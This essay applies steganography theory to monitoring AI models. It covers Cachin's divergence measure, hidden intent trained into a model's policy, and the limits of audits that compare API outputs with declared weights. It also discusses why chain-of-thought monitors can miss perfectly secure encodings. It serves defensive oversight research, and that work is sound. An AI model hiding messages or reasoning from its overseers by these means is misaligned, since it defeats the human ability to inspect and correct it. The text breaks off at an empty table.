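# Detecting hidden messages when an AI model's own behaviour is the only standard of comparison

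## Detection against an innocent distribution, and the case where there is none

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that nobody suspects a message is there. Encryption scrambles a message but doesn't hide the fact that someone has sent a secret. Steganalysis tries to detect steganography, usually with statistics. The analyst knows roughly what ordinary letters, photographs or sound files look like, and searches a suspect one for small differences.

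Detecting hidden messages matters to AI safety because people oversee AI systems largely by reading what the systems write. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, often write out their working before they answer, and developers check this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. A model that could hide information in that text from the overseer would defeat the check. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point to early signs that current models can do this, and to the lack of any principled way to detect or measure it.

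Statistical tests for hidden messages look for departures from ordinary text. A prisoner's letters can be compared with ordinary letters, which exist whether or not he is hiding something in his. When a model writes the text, the standard of comparison is the model's own usual behaviour. If training has built a hidden message or purpose into that behaviour, there may be no departure to find, even if the message or purpose is not cleverly hidden.

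### The prisoners and the warden

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons gave the problem its standard form in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden's agents carry the letters and the warden reads every one. He allows the correspondence as long as it looks open and innocent, but if he finds a cipher or suspects a code, he puts both men in solitary confinement. So the prisoners must hide their plans in letters that innocent prisoners might write, and the warden must decide whether a letter contains a hidden message.

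The story has real counterparts. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) describes how postal censors in the Second World War crossed out long strings of digits and sometimes deleted harmless sentences at random, in case they carried hidden messages. According to *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (Berndt and Liśkiewicz, 2017), Simmons's model grew out of work on the SALT II arms treaty in the late 1970s. The risk there was that somebody might replace an honest cryptographic tool with a doctored one, whose output would look right but leak secrets. That risk is closer to the case of an AI model than the story is, because the doubt is about how the system producing the output was built.

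A warden who only reads and judges letters can err by accusing an innocent writer (a false alarm) or by passing a letter that holds a hidden message (a miss). Most detectors compute a score and flag any letter that scores above a threshold, so moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Böhme (2010), in the detection textbook *Advanced Statistical Steganalysis*, notes that people generally regard false alarms as the more serious mistake in surveillance. The warden is usually assumed to know everything about the prisoners' method except their key, the secret information they agreed on before their arrest.

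### Cachin's measure of security

Christian Cachin turned the warden's problem into a formula in 1998. Let P_C be the cover distribution, the probabilities with which innocent texts occur. Let P_S be the probabilities with which message-bearing texts occur. The warden holds one text and must say which distribution it came from. How well he can possibly do depends on how far apart the two lie, and Cachin measured that by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

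D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) · log₂ [ P_C(x) / P_S(x) ]

Each text x has one probability under the innocent distribution and another under the message-sender's. The measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over innocent texts and expressed in bits. It is zero exactly when the two distributions agree on every text, and it grows as the sender becomes less likely to produce typical innocent texts.

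A limit on the warden follows in a few lines. Write α for his false-alarm rate and β for his miss rate. Whatever method he uses, it boils a whole text down to one of two verdicts, and boiling data down can never push two distributions further apart. The divergence between his verdicts on innocent texts and his verdicts on message-bearing ones is therefore at most the divergence between the texts themselves:

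α · log₂ [ α / (1 − β) ] + (1 − α) · log₂ [ (1 − α) / β ] ≤ D(P_C‖P_S)

Now suppose the warden allows no false alarms, so α = 0. The first term vanishes, the second becomes log₂(1/β), and the inequality rearranges to β ≥ 2^(−D). At a divergence of 1 bit he misses at least half of the message-bearing texts, and at 3 bits at least an eighth. An actual warden may miss many more.

Divergence adds up over independent texts. If a scheme has a divergence of a tenth of a bit per letter, the floor on misses is 93% for one letter. After a hundred letters, the total divergence is 10 bits and the floor has dropped to about one in a thousand. Divergence stays at zero only if the scheme is "perfectly secure" (D = 0), meaning that texts with hidden messages occur with exactly the same probabilities as innocent ones. Whatever rule the warden adopts, he then accuses guilty and innocent writers at the same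 rate, and more computing power or more letters cannot help him. Anwar and colleagues point out that such schemes are feasible in practice, partly because modern generative models leave so much room for choice in each sentence.

Hopper and colleagues loosened the requirement to suit wardens with finite time. In their game, the warden may draw as many samples as he likes from the innocent channel. He then queries a second source and must say whether it is the prisoners' encoder, hiding messages he picks, or an innocent source giving texts of the same length. His advantage is the difference between how often he answers "encoder" when the source is the encoder and when it is innocent. A scheme is secure if no warden within a stated budget of time and queries has an advantage above some tiny number. The two distributions may differ, as long as no warden could notice within the budget.

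Cachin's version and the computational version by Hopper and colleagues both start from a source of innocent text. Cachin takes the source's probabilities as given, while Hopper and colleagues let the warden draw samples from it.

### Where a language model's words come from

A language model takes some text and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Tokens are common words or fragments of words, and *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) puts a typical vocabulary at about 100,000 of them. To write, the program draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats with new probabilities. This drawing is called sampling. If "but" has probability 0.5 at some point, about half of all draws there give "but". The model's policy is the whole rule that gives each possible output a probability in each context. The model's weights,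 the numerical settings that training adjusts, determine this rule.

A message can be hidden in the policy itself or in the draws from it. If someone tampers with the draws but leaves the policy unchanged, Cachin's theory applies directly, because the policy serves as P_C and anyone with the weights can compute it. Böhme calls sources like this artificial channels, in contrast to empirical ones such as photographs, whose true pixel distribution nobody knows. An artificial channel's distribution doesn't need to be estimated, since, in Böhme's words, "the symbol generating process is the model".

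Böhme set artificial channels aside because he considered them irrelevant to practical steganography. One of his worries was that using them would look suspicious. For example, opposition supporters in an authoritarian state would attract attention if they suddenly started exchanging computer-generated fractals. Exchanging text from a language model no longer attracts attention in this way.

The other place is the policy, where training can make the model's choices depend on information or aims that the overseer has not approved and cannot identify from the text. We call this hidden intent in the policy. Here, every output is sampled from the model's own probabilities without interference, and there was never an untouched original to alter.

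### "But" and "however"

An example shows how this affects the warden. Suppose a company uses a model to answer customers' letters, and each reply has one place where "but" and "however" would work equally well. Half the customers write formally and half casually. The prompt, the text the model receives, also includes a line from the company's files saying whether the customer's account is under investigation for fraud. For simplicity, half the accounts are under investigation, and formal and casual writers are equally likely to be investigated.

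Two versions of the model could write replies that are identical except for this one word. The word would depend on the customer's tone in one version and on the line about the investigation in the other. The rest of the reply would reveal neither the tone nor the investigation.

| Customer's letter | Account | Version that follows tone | Version that follows the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | Clear | but | but |
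| Casual | Under investigation | but | however |
| Formal | Clear | however | but |
| Formal | Under investigation | however | however |

A warden who reads only the replies sees "however" half the time from either version. The frequencies of pairs and runs of replies also match, because each reply goes to a new customer and is like an independent toss of a fair coin. If he takes the tone-following version as his innocent standard, the secret-following version has zero divergence from it and is therefore perfectly secure in Cachin's sense. But an accomplice who knows the code learns from each reply whether that customer is under investigation, which is one bit per reply.

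Real policies are rarely this extreme. A trained model might write "however" with probability 0.55 when the account is under investigation and 0.45 when it is clear. The overall frequency is still exactly one half, but the leak shrinks to about 0.007 bits per reply and becomes very hard to notice by eye, even for someone who has the prompts.

If the warden does get the prompts, and the weights too, he can run the model on all four kinds of letter, fill in the table and learn exactly which rule the model follows. But he can't tell from the weights or the table which rule is the innocent one, because that depends on what the company has sanctioned. The company's house style may call for more formal wording to customers under investigation, in which case the second version is behaving as it should. Or tone may be the sensitive matter, because it reveals something about the customer's schooling.

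The warden might try to avoid the question by using the model as its own standard, with P_C equal to the policy. But P_S is also the policy, since the model writes from it, so D(P_C‖P_S) is zero for every model anyone could train, including both the version that follows tone and the version that follows the secret. Knowing the cover distribution more precisely would help a traditional steganalyst, but it would not help this warden, even if he knew the distribution to any precision he liked.

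### The price of a wrong standard

He could of course bring in a standard from outside. Suppose he has a large collection of ordinary business letters, all perfectly innocent, in which "but" takes 60% of such places and "however" 40%. He adopts that as P_C and turns to a writer who honestly uses each word half the time. The divergence per choice is

0.6 · log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 · log₂(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.158 − 0.129 = 0.029 bits

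The divergence per choice is tiny, but over 100 independent choices it adds up to 2.9 bits, which is enough to cause many false accusations. If the warden accuses anyone who writes "but" fewer than 55 times in 100, he expects to wrongly accuse about 13% of innocent writers. His actual chance of accusing an honest writer who chooses "but" half the time is about 82%.

More evidence makes this worse. With 1,000 choices and a cutoff of 550, he believes his false-alarm rate is below one in a thousand, but he accuses the honest writer about 99.9% of the time. He is right that the writer differs from the business letters, but wrong to conclude from this that the writer is hiding a message.

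A test that uses the wrong standard also misses some hidden messages. A writer who picks words to encode a secret, while keeping the use of "but" at 60% overall, matches the collection exactly and passes.

Anwar and colleagues describe the usual way of looking for hidden messages in language models' output as informal rules of thumb, such as using another model to flag chains of thought that look suspicious or illegible. They argue that this fails in both directions, because hidden content can look entirely normal and strange text can be a harmless leftover of training. They reproduce a passage of odd wording from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and say it is unclear whether the passage is benign or an attempt at encoded reasoning.

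### Is the demand for a reference circular?

The natural remedy is a standard that fits the model under suspicion. Anwar and colleagues argue that the classical approach cannot supply one for the reasoning of language models. The classical test requires a distribution of benign reasoning, and estimating that distribution requires samples known to be benign. To collect those samples, somebody must already be able to tell which reasoning is steganographic, which is the ability the test was supposed to provide. Anwar and colleagues also point out that normal reasoning varies a great deal between models and training procedures, so a reference from one model may not fit another.

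An experienced steganalyst might not be troubled by this, because the classical definition was always relative. Cachin's D measures the distance from whatever distribution people have agreed to treat as innocent, and nobody has ever had the true distribution of letters or photographs.

Hopper and colleagues give their players samples instead of probabilities because in many cases nobody has characterised the full distribution, for example when the source is a human being or a video camera pointed at a complex scene. They also assume that the players can draw independent samples from the source and rewind it, but they warn that a human source may not allow this and that a real warden would exploit the difference. Böhme goes further in *An Epistemological Approach to Steganography* (2009), arguing that the prisoners' problem is partly empirical and that defining this part away leaves a much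 simpler problem. On this view, the warden has to estimate a language model's behaviour, as he would for any other source.

Anwar and colleagues grant that security in the classical theory is relative to an assumed cover distribution and to the adversary's computing power. Their own framework includes the classical definition as the special case where the only task is to tell the cover distribution apart from the distribution of outputs with hidden messages.

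The reply is right about the definition, but the problem remains because the classical warden can improve his assumption and the model's overseer may not be able to. How ordinary people write to their families is a fact about the world outside the prison, so a warden who has it wrong can correct his assumption by reading more letters. If he collects them from households with no connection to the prisoners, he can trust them without first checking each one for codes. He can likewise trust photographs taken with a camera he bought himself. More samples from a suspect model only show more precisely how that model behaves. Anwar and colleagues draw a similar contrast between channels whose physical properties can fix a cover distribution from outside and reasoning, where the model itself determines the distribution.

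This suggests that "circular" is the right word for a reference drawn from the suspect's own output, but too strong for one from elsewhere. Using a reference from elsewhere doesn't require anyone to sort benign reasoning from steganographic reasoning, if there are independent grounds for trusting its source. The warden with the business letters had such grounds, since his letters really were innocent. He still went wrong, because he had no reason to expect this writer to use "but" as often as the writers of those letters did. An outside reference therefore needs support for two assumptions, that it is clean and that an innocent suspect's output would resemble it. For language models, the second may well be harder to establish, given how much honest models differ.

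Anwar and colleagues think any way of measuring steganography, including their own, needs a baseline for what information is easy to get at. Without one, they say, it makes no sense to ask whether a text holds hidden information. They use a reader as their baseline, and they accept that the answer depends on which reader they choose.

### What detection could still mean

Without a known innocent distribution, someone who reports a hidden message in a model's policy could mean one of three things.

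When there is no innocent distribution, detecting a hidden message could mean finding that the output departs from a substitute reference. The substitute might be a published specification of how the model should behave, a copy of the model from before the suspect training, or the outputs on which several models agree. Suppose a company's letter-writing model chooses words according to a secret, and the company kept an earlier copy that chooses them according to tone. The overall word counts of the two copies match, but comparing their letters prompt by prompt shows different words in half of them. This establishes that the copies differ, but to conclude that the current one is leaking the secret, the company also needs a reason to believe that the earlier one was clean.

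They could mean that the output depends on something it should not depend on. To test this, they can change only the line about the investigation in the prompt and see whether the word changes. It always changes in the secret-following version and never changes in the tone-following version. This test requires a decision about which dependences are forbidden, but it does not require an innocent distribution.

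Changing the prompt can reveal a hidden message that counting words would miss. A third version might write "however" when exactly one of these is true: the letter is formal, or the account is under investigation. If half the letters in each group are formal, "however" appears equally often for accounts under investigation and for clear ones, so a tally shows no link between the word and the secret. But changing the line about the investigation while keeping the tone the same flips the word every time.

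It is hard to know what to change. A rule triggered by one particular combination of twenty yes-or-no features of the prompt applies to only one of 1,048,576 possible combinations, so an overseer who has not guessed the features is unlikely to find it.

They could also mean that the text gives some reader an advantage. People usually hide messages for a purpose, as Simmons's prisoners do to plan their escape, so Anwar and colleagues reason that hidden content should eventually show in what its recipient can do. The accomplice who knows the code can say which accounts are under investigation every time, while an equally able reader without the code is right half the time. This difference of 50 percentage points exists even though the replies are perfectly secure by Cachin's measure. Anwar and colleagues base their measure, the steganographic gap, on this kind of comparison. The auditor must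 choose what to test the readers on. If he gives both readers the replies of the secret-following version and asks them to guess the customer's tone, each is right half the time and he finds no gap.

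## Checking outputs against a published specification or the declared weights

Unlike a prisoner's letters, an encryption program can be checked against a public algorithm. A tester can work out what an honest program would output and compare that with the output of the program on her computer. She might do this because somebody could have replaced the honest program with one that leaks her key or messages. Cryptographers call this replacement an algorithm substitution attack. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) gave a formal model of it after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance.

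### Subverted encryption software

In the model, an honest program takes a user's key and a message and returns a ciphertext, the scrambled text sent over the network. The subverted program takes the same inputs but also holds a secret key belonging to the attacker, whom Bellare and colleagues call big brother. They require subverted ciphertexts to still decrypt normally, a condition they call decryptability, because users would soon notice garbled messages.

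Two games measure how well the attack works. In both, a coin toss decides whether a player receives ciphertexts from the honest program or the subverted one, and the player must say which. In the detection game, the player is a tester who knows the users' keys but not big brother's. In the surveillance game, the player is big brother, who knows his own key but not the users'. A player's advantage, measured as in the game of Hopper and colleagues, is 0 for someone who can only guess and 1 for someone who is always right. Big brother wants the testers' advantage to be near 0 and his own near 1. An encryption scheme resists him if his advantage stays negligible whatever program he substitutes.

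The set-up looks like Simmons's prison, with the tester as warden and big brother as the accomplice outside. Berndt and Liśkiewicz proved that the two problems are equivalent. They treat the honest program as a channel that produces ciphertexts with certain probabilities, given the key and messages. They show how to turn any secure way of hiding messages in that channel into an undetectable substitution attack, and vice versa. A tester who could detect the attack could therefore also detect the hidden messages. A similar argument covers any algorithm that uses randomness.

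Unlike most wardens, the tester knows Cachin's cover distribution exactly, because the published algorithm gives it to her. She can still miss a hidden message if the algorithm makes random choices. Bellare and colleagues show that an attacker, whom they call big brother, can undetectably subvert a wide class of randomised encryption schemes, and that about seven bits of randomness per ciphertext are enough. Many schemes start each message with a random 128-bit value. The standard may require the program to choose this value uniformly, but nobody can establish from the values alone that it did, a problem Bellare and colleagues call "the danger of choice".

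### Why a single right answer helps

A deterministic algorithm makes no random choices, so each set of inputs has one correct output. The tester can run the honest algorithm herself and detect a substituted program if its output differs by even one bit. Berndt and Liśkiewicz explain that an encryption program using ten bits of randomness can reliably hide at most ten bits in one ciphertext, and a program using none cannot reliably hide any.

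Bellare and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds even if nobody reruns the algorithm. It requires the scheme to have unique ciphertexts, which is a stronger condition than determinism. For any key, message, accompanying data and state of the recipient's software, at most one ciphertext may decrypt to that message. The decryptability condition requires whatever the subverted program sends to decrypt to the user's message. The honest program's ciphertext is the only one that does, so the two programs produce identical output and big brother's advantage is exactly zero.

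In a deterministic encryption scheme, the honest program produces only one ciphertext for a given message, but the recipient's software may accept others. A subverted program could hide information in its choice among them. A tester who reran the honest algorithm would notice the substitution, but a recipient who only decrypts would not.

Even with a deterministic specification, a tester can try only some of the possible inputs, so a program that deviates from the specification on one input she has no reason to try will pass. Berndt and Liśkiewicz note a related criticism, that the results of Bellare and colleagues rely crucially on every subverted ciphertext decrypting correctly. Information can also leak through the timing of messages, which Bellare and colleagues leave outside their model.

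### Which model is answering?

For a language model, the closest equivalent to a published algorithm is a set of declared weights plus a sampling rule. Many companies sell access to models whose weights are public. Customers send prompts through an API (a programming interface) and get text back, but they can't see what runs on the server. The provider may have swapped in a smaller model, trained the model further, or quantized it, which means storing the weights at lower precision to save money. A customer can check for such changes if she can run the declared weights on a machine she trusts.

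Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to the reference, collects several replies from each, and asks whether both sets could have come from one distribution. To measure the difference they use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 · E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two reference replies to a prompt, z and z′ are two API replies to it, and k counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. E is the average. The measure is positive if replies from the same source resemble each other more than replies from different sources do. To estimate how large a value chance alone would produce, the auditor repeatedly draws both samples from the reference and computes the measure. The auditor raises the alarm if the value for the API's replies is larger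 than nearly all of the values computed this way.

For example, suppose each reply is one word, and the reference writes "but" half the time while the API always does. Two reference replies match half the time, two API replies always match, and a reference reply and an API reply match half the time. The MMD is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

This way of comparing replies can miss differences between models. Suppose each reply contains two choices between "but" and "however". One model always uses the same word twice and another always uses both, with each word equally common in each place. Any two replies then agree in one place on average, whichever models they come from, so the MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, even though a single reply is enough to tell the models apart. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can be zero for different distributions, but they prefer it because measures without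 this defect need far more samples.

The simulations used 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia and an average of ten replies to each. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, so it detected the typical alteration in about three out of four trials. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

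In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints, each a company's version of one of four Llama models. They accepted an endpoint if it matched the weights released by Meta, Llama's developer, at full or 16-bit precision. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

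### One reply per prompt

A dishonest provider might recognise an auditor's unusual queries and send them to the genuine model. To avoid this, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use ordinary user prompts and send each one to the API only once. For each prompt, they draw 100 replies from the reference model and check where the API's reply falls among them.

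The auditor scores each reply to put the replies in order. At every position in a reply, the reference model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the reply, so a reply full of unlikely tokens scores high. If 30 of the 100 reference replies score below the API's reply and four tie with it, the API's reply gets a random position between 0.30 and 0.34. When the API runs the declared model, these positions spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts. The auditor uses a standard statistical test to check whether the positions from 100 prompts depart from an even spread.

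Zhu and colleagues also considered providers who cheat on only some requests. They varied the share of replies from a substitute model from 0 to 100% and averaged the detection rate over that range. A test that always detected the substitute would score close to 1, while one that raised alarms at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

| Model | Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|---|
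| Gemma-2-9B | 4-bit version | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8-bit version | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4-bit version | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8-bit version | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit version | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Mistral-7B | 8-bit version | 0.049 | 0.090 |

For the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, the rank-based test did no better than raising alarms at random. It did much better, scoring between 0.86 and 0.90, when the provider secretly added instructions designed to override the model's safety training. Zhu and colleagues did not try the test against a provider who knows how it works.

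On commercial services, the rank-based test rejected Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of trials when Nebius served it and 99% when Novita did. For Mistral-7B on Hugging Face, the MMD test rejected the model in every trial, but the rank-based test did so in only 19%. The cause was a missing space at the start of each reply. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

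The missing space is a small example of the wrong-standard problem, where a harmless difference looks like misconduct. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists other ways honest providers differ, including sampling settings, default instructions and server software, and notes that they usually don't document these choices. An audit against a single reference set-up can therefore mistake a legitimate choice for a substitution. *AgentProv* (2026) tries to avoid this by comparing which software tools a model calls, since small changes to the prompt rarely affect that choice. Its test distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions tried.

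An auditor can also check a model without having its weights. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares 250 fresh replies with a stored statistical fingerprint of the claimed model. Across 16 models, this clearly separated honest service from full substitution. The auditor must trust whichever server supplied the replies for the fingerprint.

### Fixing the random draws

When an auditor compares distributions, the provider can still choose among many plausible replies, much as big brother can choose among ciphertexts when encryption is randomised. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this freedom by having the provider and the auditor share a seed, the starting number that determines all of a computer's random numbers. Sampling then becomes almost deterministic, so the auditor can check individual tokens.

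In the sampling method they study, the model gives each possible token a score, the program adds random noise to every score, and the token with the highest total wins. The auditor feeds the prompt and the provider's finished reply through her own copy of the model in a single pass, recreates the noise from the seed, and works out which token should have won at each position. She then computes the gap

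δ = (ℓ[v] + T · g[v]) − (ℓ[c] + T · g[c])

where v is the token that wins on her machine, c is the token in the provider's reply, ℓ is the model's score, g is the noise, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance matters. The gap is zero when the tokens agree. She caps very large gaps and averages the result over many tokens.

Honest replies don't match perfectly, because computers round numbers and different hardware adds them in a different order. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input, with no random draws, gave 80 different outputs. In their own tests, though, more than 98% of tokens matched, and there were usually only two or three candidates for the rest.

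With 300 tokens, a random batch from a 4-bit model had a larger average gap than an honest batch in more than 99.9% of comparisons. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory at 8-bit precision, took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect. The rank-based and MMD tests would need many more samples, and some of their failures are easier to exploit. For instance, a cheating provider can adjust the temperature until the average probability of its tokens looks right. Doing so defeated a simpler check based on that average, but not the comparison under a shared seed.

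Someone hiding a message in the draws might alter only a few of them. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault with a similar pattern, in which 1% of the time the sampler chose between the two most likely tokens with equal probability. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap did not reveal the fault when honest replies came from a mixture of hardware, but counting only the very largest gaps revealed it reliably with 10,000 tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) applies the shared-seed approach to hidden messages from a compromised server.

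A quicker check compares the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce its scores, and can detect 4-bit quantization from two tokens. But matching activations only show that the right model processed the text, not that the tokens were sampled honestly, so this check would miss a message hidden in the sampling.

Most commercial providers would need only small changes to allow seed checks, but they would have to accept a seed and disclose their sampling method. If they don't, an auditor can set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token. Karvonen and colleagues did this with five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's replies were close to the reference, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra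 differed more, though Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference in their replies. A provider could also pass this test at temperature zero and still cheat on ordinary requests.

### When the purpose is in the weights

All these tests look for tampering between the weights and the text. Suppose the letter-writing company declares weights that choose "but" or "however" by the customer's tone, and somebody at the hosting provider alters the sampling so that the word reveals whether the account is under investigation. Half the letters now contain a different word from the one the declared weights would choose. If an auditor runs those weights on the prompts for ten letters, the chance of finding no mismatch is less than one in a thousand.

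Comparing outputs with those of the declared weights can't reveal a hidden purpose that the developer trained into those weights. When the auditor downloads the weights and runs them on the same prompts, every word matches because the reference has the same hidden purpose.

The same training can count as tampering or as part of the reference, depending on when it happens. Gao and colleagues detected 42 steps of fine-tuning by comparing the fine-tuned model with the weights from before those steps. If Meta had done the same fine-tuning before release, an auditor using the released weights would have compared the fine-tuned model with itself, and would have needed an earlier copy, such as the base model, to see any difference.

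Berndt and Liśkiewicz mention Dual_EC_DRBG, a cryptographic standard for generating random numbers, as an example of the US National Security Agency manipulating standards. Anyone who knew how the constants in its specification had been constructed could predict later outputs. A program that followed the specification exactly would have contained this back door and still passed any comparison with the specification.

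The secret-following model can leak even though it makes no random choice between "but" and "however". The theorem about deterministic algorithms only rules out messages sent by departing from the honest algorithm. This model sends its message by following its own algorithm, which nobody has shown to be honest.

An encryption standard is short enough for outsiders to read and dispute line by line, though Dual_EC_DRBG shows that this doesn't guarantee the standard is safe. Weights are billions of numbers set by training, and publishing them lets others reproduce a model's behaviour but doesn't explain what the behaviour is for. A passed test is still useful because it is evidence against tampering by the provider, which shifts suspicion to the developer and the training data.

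### Could a written policy be the specification?

Some developers publish a document, sometimes called a constitution, that describes how their model should behave. Training can produce a model that violates this document, so checking outputs against it can reveal departures that checking them against the declared weights would miss. For example, an auditor may find the model giving advice the document forbids, even though its weights are exactly the declared ones.

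A published specification rules out some replies but leaves many others open. An instruction to be honest and helpful doesn't determine whether to write "but" or "however". If a letter has 30 places where two wordings are equally good, it has about a billion acceptable versions, and a model can send 30 bits by choosing among them. An auditor who checks each letter against the specification will approve every version.

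The developer could require the model to choose at random between equally good wordings, but this would have the same problem as the random value in an encryption scheme, because the secret-following model also writes each word half the time. A document that fixed the probability of every reply to every prompt would amount to a second language model, and someone would have to vouch for that model too. Prescribing the exact wording of every reply would close the channel, but it would also make the model unnecessary, because the company could use form letters instead.

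A written policy is more useful for defining what a reply may depend on. For example, it might forbid the wording from depending on whether an account is under investigation, which an auditor can check by changing only the line of the prompt that gives the account's status. Such rules cover only the dependences that someone thought to include, and broader principles leave room for dispute.

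## Looking for the odd one out among many senders

Photographs have no published specification, so image steganalysts can't work out what a clean version of a suspect file would have looked like. Instead, they train detectors to recognise the statistical differences between clean pictures and copies with hidden messages. These detectors often fail on pictures from another source, because cameras, file formats and editing software leave statistical traces of their own. Steganalysts call this problem cover-source mismatch.

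*Universal Batch Steganalysis* (Pevný, 2014), the final report on Tomáš Pevný's project with Andrew Ker, gives error rates for pictures by nine users of a photo-sharing site. When the training and test pictures came from the same photographer, the detector wrongly flagged 2% of clean pictures as containing hidden messages. When they came from different photographers, it wrongly flagged 16.5%. Pevný and Ker also tried a detector that could return "don't know". On pictures by unfamiliar photographers, it wrongly flagged only 3 to 4% of clean pictures, but it returned "don't know" for about 54% of the pictures it examined.

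### Comparing senders with one another

*Identifying a steganographer in realistic and heterogeneous data sets* (Ker and Pevný, 2012) refines an approach the pair had proposed a year earlier. The steganalyst watches a network where many people post pictures and looks for the person whose pictures, taken together, differ most from everyone else's, rather than judging each picture separately. The other senders' pictures replace the collection of clean training pictures, and the steganalyst doesn't need to know which hiding program the guilty person uses.

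The method first reduces each picture to 274 numbers, called features. Researchers designed the features to change when somebody hides a message in the picture but to depend little on what the picture shows. The method then rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally.

It then measures the distance between every pair of senders with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gao and colleagues used to compare replies from two servers. Here the function k compares the features of two pictures instead of counting matching tokens. With the simplest choice of k, the result is close to the squared distance between the two senders' average features.

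Finally, the program looks for senders who are far from the rest. In 2011, Ker and Pevný did this by repeatedly merging the most similar senders into clusters, expecting the guilty to end up apart from the innocent majority. In 2012 they switched to a score called the local outlier factor (LOF). For a sender p, the program finds the k nearest other senders (k is now just a number, such as 10) and computes

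reach(p, q) = the larger of d(p, q) and the distance from q to q's own k-th nearest neighbour

density(p) = 1 / (average of reach(p, q) over p's k nearest neighbours)

LOF(p) = (average density of those neighbours) / density(p)

where d is the distance between two senders. If p is 3 units from each of her neighbours, and they are all 1 unit from theirs, her density is 1/3 and theirs is 1, so her score is 3. A score near 1 means that a sender is about as close to her neighbours as they are to theirs. Because the score is relative, it doesn't penalise someone merely for belonging to a loosely spread group. The program ranks all senders by score and puts the most suspicious first.

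### One guilty sender among 1,600

For their main experiments, Ker and Pevný used public pictures from a social network, 200 from each of 4,000 people who identified themselves as members of Oxford University. In each run they drew 100, 400 or 1,600 of these people, took 100 pictures from each, and made one person guilty by hiding a message in that person's pictures. They did 500 runs for each set-up and recorded the guilty person's average rank. With 100 people, perfect detection gives an average rank of 1 and guessing gives 50.5.

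Pevný reports that the method correctly identified users of F5, a publicly available program for hiding messages, when the message exceeded 0.15 bits per non-zero coefficient. Coefficients are the numbers in which a JPEG file stores a picture, so this is about one bit for every seven non-zero numbers.

Shorter messages were harder to find. When messages of 0.1 bits per coefficient were packed into as few pictures as possible, the detector ranked the guilty person 40th out of 100 on average using a newer set of 7,850 features. Most of those features only added noise. Ker and Pevný then used pictures with known hidden messages to find the combinations of features that respond most to hiding. The average rank improved to 1.6 if those messages came from F5 and to between 1.9 and 8.8 if they came from one of four other programs. The steganalyst therefore doesn't need to know the exact program,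 but knowing roughly what hiding does to a picture helps a great deal.

A guilty sender can also blend in because the steganalyst has chosen the wrong way to measure difference. In *Feature Bagging for Steganographer Identification*, Wu (2018) ran the same kind of test with 50 senders and 100 pictures each. On lightly compressed pictures, the guilty sender's average rank was no better than guessing, even at 0.3 bits per coefficient. When Wu replaced the MMD with straight-line distance, detection worked again on the same pictures.

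### What the ranking takes for granted

The method assumes that most senders are innocent and that innocent senders resemble each other. If most people on a network used the same hiding program, their pictures would be the norm, and an innocent sender could get the highest anomaly score.

A ranking always puts someone first, even when every sender on the network is innocent. Ker and Pevný knew that each run contained exactly one guilty sender because they had put one there. They assumed that none of the real users was guilty, and left checking this outside the project.

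To accuse someone, the steganalyst needs a threshold, and must know how high innocent people score to set it. Kaziakhmedov, Fridrich and Bas (2025), in *Effect of Acquisition Noise Outliers on Steganalysis*, warn that high false-alarm rates make it harder to find a steganographer on a large social network. If a threshold wrongly flags 1% of innocent people, it will flag about 40 of them in a network of 4,000. Pevný describes the ranking as a first step that provides intelligence, with guilt still to be proved.

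The social network also made its users' pictures more alike by recompressing them all to the same quality setting and a fairly uniform size, which removed differences that disturb the features. Text from language models doesn't go through a comparable process before it reaches a reader.

### Every honest model is an odd one out

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how much models differ by training classifiers to identify which model wrote a text. A classifier would do no better than chance if the models all wrote alike. They gave the same prompts to each model, collected 11,000 responses from each, trained a classifier on 10,000 of each model's responses and tested it on the rest.

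| Sources to tell apart | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
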